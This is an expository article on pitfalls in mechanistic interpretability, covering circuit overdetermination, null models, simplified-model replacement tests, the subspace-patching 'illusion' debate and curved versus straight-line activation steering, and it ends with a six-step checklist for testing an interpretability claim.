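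Overdetermination occurs when the network itself has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. In the paper's example, the input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher looking for a circuit sets everything outside a candidate to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the pair all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable.

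A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The circuit with only $A$ fails when the researcher sets $B$ to 1. Only the circuit with both predicts every result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until someone finds those interventions.

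The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. For other work, null models usually take little compute, since shuffling labels or rotating saved activations requires no retraining, even for a large model.

Even when a structure beats a null model, showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. Interventions need null models too, because Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed even on networks with random weights.

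## Testing explanations on new inputs and by intervention

Someone who explains part of a network with four principal components or a handful of clusters claims that whatever they left out makes little difference. Researchers can test this by running the network with the simplified version in place of the original and comparing the outputs. They can also use the explanation to predict the output of a particular intervention, then check the prediction. Either test provides stronger evidence than a plot, but a replacement may match the original only on familiar inputs, and an intervention may produce an effect that never occurs in a normal run.

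A replacement test also does not show how the network reaches its outputs. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time always gives the same answer as one that computes $n(n+1)/2$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement of outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps also match the network's.

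### A transformer that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The networks had to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent unclosed bracket.

Each network had two layers, each with one attention head that draws most heavily on the earlier tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. Plots of the keys and queries suggested an algorithm that other researchers had already written by hand. Its first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averages these values over the string so far, which gives the current depth divided by the number of brackets. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current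 depth. In `([{}]`, for example, the depths after each bracket are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the network should predict `)`.

The team then tested how much of the second layer's keys and queries this explanation depends on. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and found their main directions with singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to PCA. They ran the network with every key and query projected onto the first few directions. In another version, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.

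With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing vectors with cluster centres led to a similar gap. The strings with familiar patterns were also much shorter, which could have explained the gap, but the simplified versions also matched the original less well on a separate set of short strings with new patterns.

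The errors suggest what the four dimensions left out. One prominent component separated odd depths from even ones, and the simplified versions tended to attend to a position an even number of places from the correct one. A head that could only distinguish odd depths from even ones would look faithful on simple strings. After `([]`, it would look for the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth and correctly find the round one. After `([{}]`, it would find the curly one, at depth 3, and get the answer wrong.

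The original model was correct about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A version with eight dimensions made many of the same mistakes at shallow depths, but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The team had computed the directions from strings no deeper than 10, so they may have missed directions that matter only for deeper nesting.

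### When the simplified model does better

Friedman and colleagues also tested a third simplification, which did not depend on any data. They gave all the second layer's attention to the best-matching key instead of dividing it among several. This "one-hot" version behaved like the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

The original network sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still predicted the wrong one. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each, the wrong type gets 60% in total. One-hot attention removes this error, so someone who studied only the one-hot version would overestimate how well the original network handles deep nesting. Studying only the four-dimensional version would lead them to underestimate how well the original handles new patterns.

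### Code in unfamiliar languages

The team repeated the SVD test on larger transformers that predict the next character of code. They trained these on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no visible drop in agreement on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict a bracket.

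The gap was largest when a model had to copy a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

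Computing the directions from more varied inputs might close only some of these gaps, because a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little variance. Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the retina, where early experiments used simple bars and grids and so could not reveal cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. The results show that agreement between a simplified network and the original on familiar inputs is weak evidence that they will agree on unfamiliar ones. However, the networks were small and the team simplified only one part at a time, so we cannot infer how large the gaps would be in a current language model.

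### A patch that works for the wrong reason

In an intervention on a single direction, researchers copy only an activation's position along that direction from one run into another. If $v$ has length 1, $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ is the activation in the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v .$$

If the output changes as it would with the other input, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the relevant feature along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

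$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second has a large output weight but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

Now patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The positions along $v$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$:

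$$(1,0,1)+(2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1 = 5 .$$

The output is exactly what an input of 5 would give, but the third unit still has the value 1. The patch used the difference in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant unit, giving it a value that no input could produce.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence about Mary and John at a store that stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, and the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass along which name came first, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction would make the two names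 equally likely.

| Patch | In the layer 8 feed-forward block | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction within it made the model much less confident. The block compresses the activation's 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of the activation's dimensions cannot affect the block's output. Most of the direction's effect depended on its component in these disconnected dimensions. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the block had learned to represent name order.

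The direction in the residual stream held up much better. Here "disconnected" means that the heads known to copy the name do not take in that part. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution at that token passes through it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about the geometry of representations. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects good explanations.

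The example in the reply is the direction $(0,0,1)$ in the copying network, which corresponds to the unit that carries the number. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and according to the reply, patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$ to that length gives an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes the test, although a footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction also passes, because both directions become the same vector once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network, where only one direction affects the output.

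Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They warn that such a percentage can exaggerate a tiny change. For instance, lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. But in GPT-2 the right name started out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a typical reduction of 46.7% would bring that down to about six times, which is a substantial change even though it rarely reverses the answer.

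Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may do no more than produce one answer. The experiment on names does not have this problem, because the team tested on new names and sentences.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the block in layer 8 might contain two parts that represent name order and cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely because the same argument would apply to nearly every feed-forward block between two components that communicate.

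### Why one direction can do more than the whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that such excesses follow from simple arithmetic. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the copying network, where patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by +4 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, by −4 along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and by +4 along $(0,0,1)$, for a total of +4. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In GPT-2's layer 8, by this approximation, the rest of the block contributes about −55%.

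The possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If both directions are the same for every pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect lies midway between them, and its effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

When $\theta$ is 0, the ratio is 1, so there is no excess. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output. At that angle, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

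The test covered fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Patching along directions from DAS had a larger effect than that in 1,103 of 1,168 cases when the training objective kept rewarding larger effects. Directions trained instead to match the effect of changing the input typically came within 3% of it, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

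In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching along a trained direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside the effect of patching a trained direction. If only the trained direction has an effect, that result is not evidence that the network normally uses that location. They also advise repeating the patch with attention weights held at their original values, since much of the trained direction's excess effect inside the models came from changes in attention.

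A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation, but this does not prove that the direction is wrong. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in the residual stream has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. Comparing the two effects helps separate what a direction can make a network do from what the network does on its own, which is what claims about a network's concepts usually concern. The comparison does not settle the argument over the word "illusion".

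### Steering along a curve or a straight line

Interventions can also test the shapes that appear in plots. Adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line, so if the natural activations lie on a curve, the line leaves it. On a ring of seven evenly spaced weekdays, the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday is 90% of the radius from the centre, but the point halfway from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from it, where few natural activations may lie.

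In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. When the distributions had means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the activations lay along a curve. When the team moved activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700, the predicted spread was far too wide by the time the predicted mean reached 500. When they instead followed a curve fitted through the average activations for the means in between, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

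Normal distributions do not by themselves require a curve. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a number $n$ is $-(n-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 uses

$$\tfrac12\big[(n-300)^2+(n-700)^2\big] = (n-500)^2+40{,}000 ,$$

and the last term affects every number equally. The result is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. A straight path between exact normal log-probabilities would therefore have worked, so the widening reflects how Llama represents and approximates these distributions.

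The curved path also had an advantage, because Sarfati and colleagues had fitted it to activations for intermediate means, including 500. Moving an activation to where natural ones lie is similar to copying in a natural one, so the natural-looking output is not surprising. They tested only lists of numbers and left ordinary language for later work.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies the same comparison to questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to the activations kept the answers' probabilities close to those in normal runs, while steering in a straight line moved them far from those values. A reverse test started from a natural path through the output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations it found resembled the original curve. This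 is better evidence than the forward test alone because it starts from the outputs.

Researchers score such paths by summing the distance, along the path, between the steered outputs and a curve fitted through the average natural outputs (*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, 2026). A low score means the outputs stay plausible, but this method relies on a curve being the right description. Gupta and colleagues found separate clusters of weekday activations in Llama, with little in between. A useful control would be a path of short straight steps from one day's average to the next. If this path scored as well as the smooth curve, the benefit would come from staying near natural activations, and the curve between them would need other evidence.

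Steering activations along a straight line is still adequate in many cases. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial data with adjustable curvature and found that its curved method had little advantage when the curvature was low. Straight steering failed at high curvature, and larger changes did more damage. A single direction can therefore work well for small changes even if the full set of activations is curved.

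### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose a researcher makes a t-SNE plot of a language model's activations for 1,000 messages to a pharmacy. One cluster contains 80 messages, most of them urgent, and the researcher labels it, "This cluster is the model's concept of urgency." The claim can be checked in six steps.

1. Write down what the claim predicts before collecting more data. New urgent messages should fall near the cluster whatever their topic, and moving a calm message's activation there should make the model advise faster action. Writing this down is not evidence for the claim, but it stops the researcher from reinterpreting a failure as a success.

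2. Look for the cluster among the full activation vectors, using the actual distances between them. If the 80 messages are clearly closer to each other than to the rest, t-SNE did not invent the separation. They may still have something other than urgency in common, such as exclamation marks.

3. Run the same analysis on a null model, for example one with the trained word vectors but random weights in the later layers. If the island appears there too, the words alone may be enough to produce it. If it does not, the trained layers probably contribute something, though not necessarily a representation of urgency.

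4. Test new messages in which urgency no longer goes with its usual signs. Some should be urgent but politely worded, others calm but full of capital letters, and some in another language. If 100 randomly chosen messages all fit the prediction, the true failure rate for messages of that kind is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce no failures only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). This gives no such assurance for other kinds of message.

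5. Intervene by moving calm messages' activations towards the cluster, and compare the replies with those after random moves of the same length. Patching in the whole activation from an urgent message shows how much effect that location has in normal use. If the move towards the cluster works and the whole patch does not, the researcher may have activated a dormant pathway. If neither works, the model may still represent urgency there, because other components can compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite a study by McGrath and colleagues that found such backups.

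6. Measure what else changed, including the language of the reply, the medicine it names, the dose and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. If the replies also become shorter or name different medicines, the intervention affects more than urgency. A clean result covers only the side effects that the researcher thought to measure.

Even if the claim passes every step, its original wording is too strong. The evidence would support a statement such as "At this layer, moving activations towards this cluster makes the model more likely to advise immediate action, for the kinds of message tested." It would not show that the model represents urgency only there, or that it groups messages as a pharmacist would.
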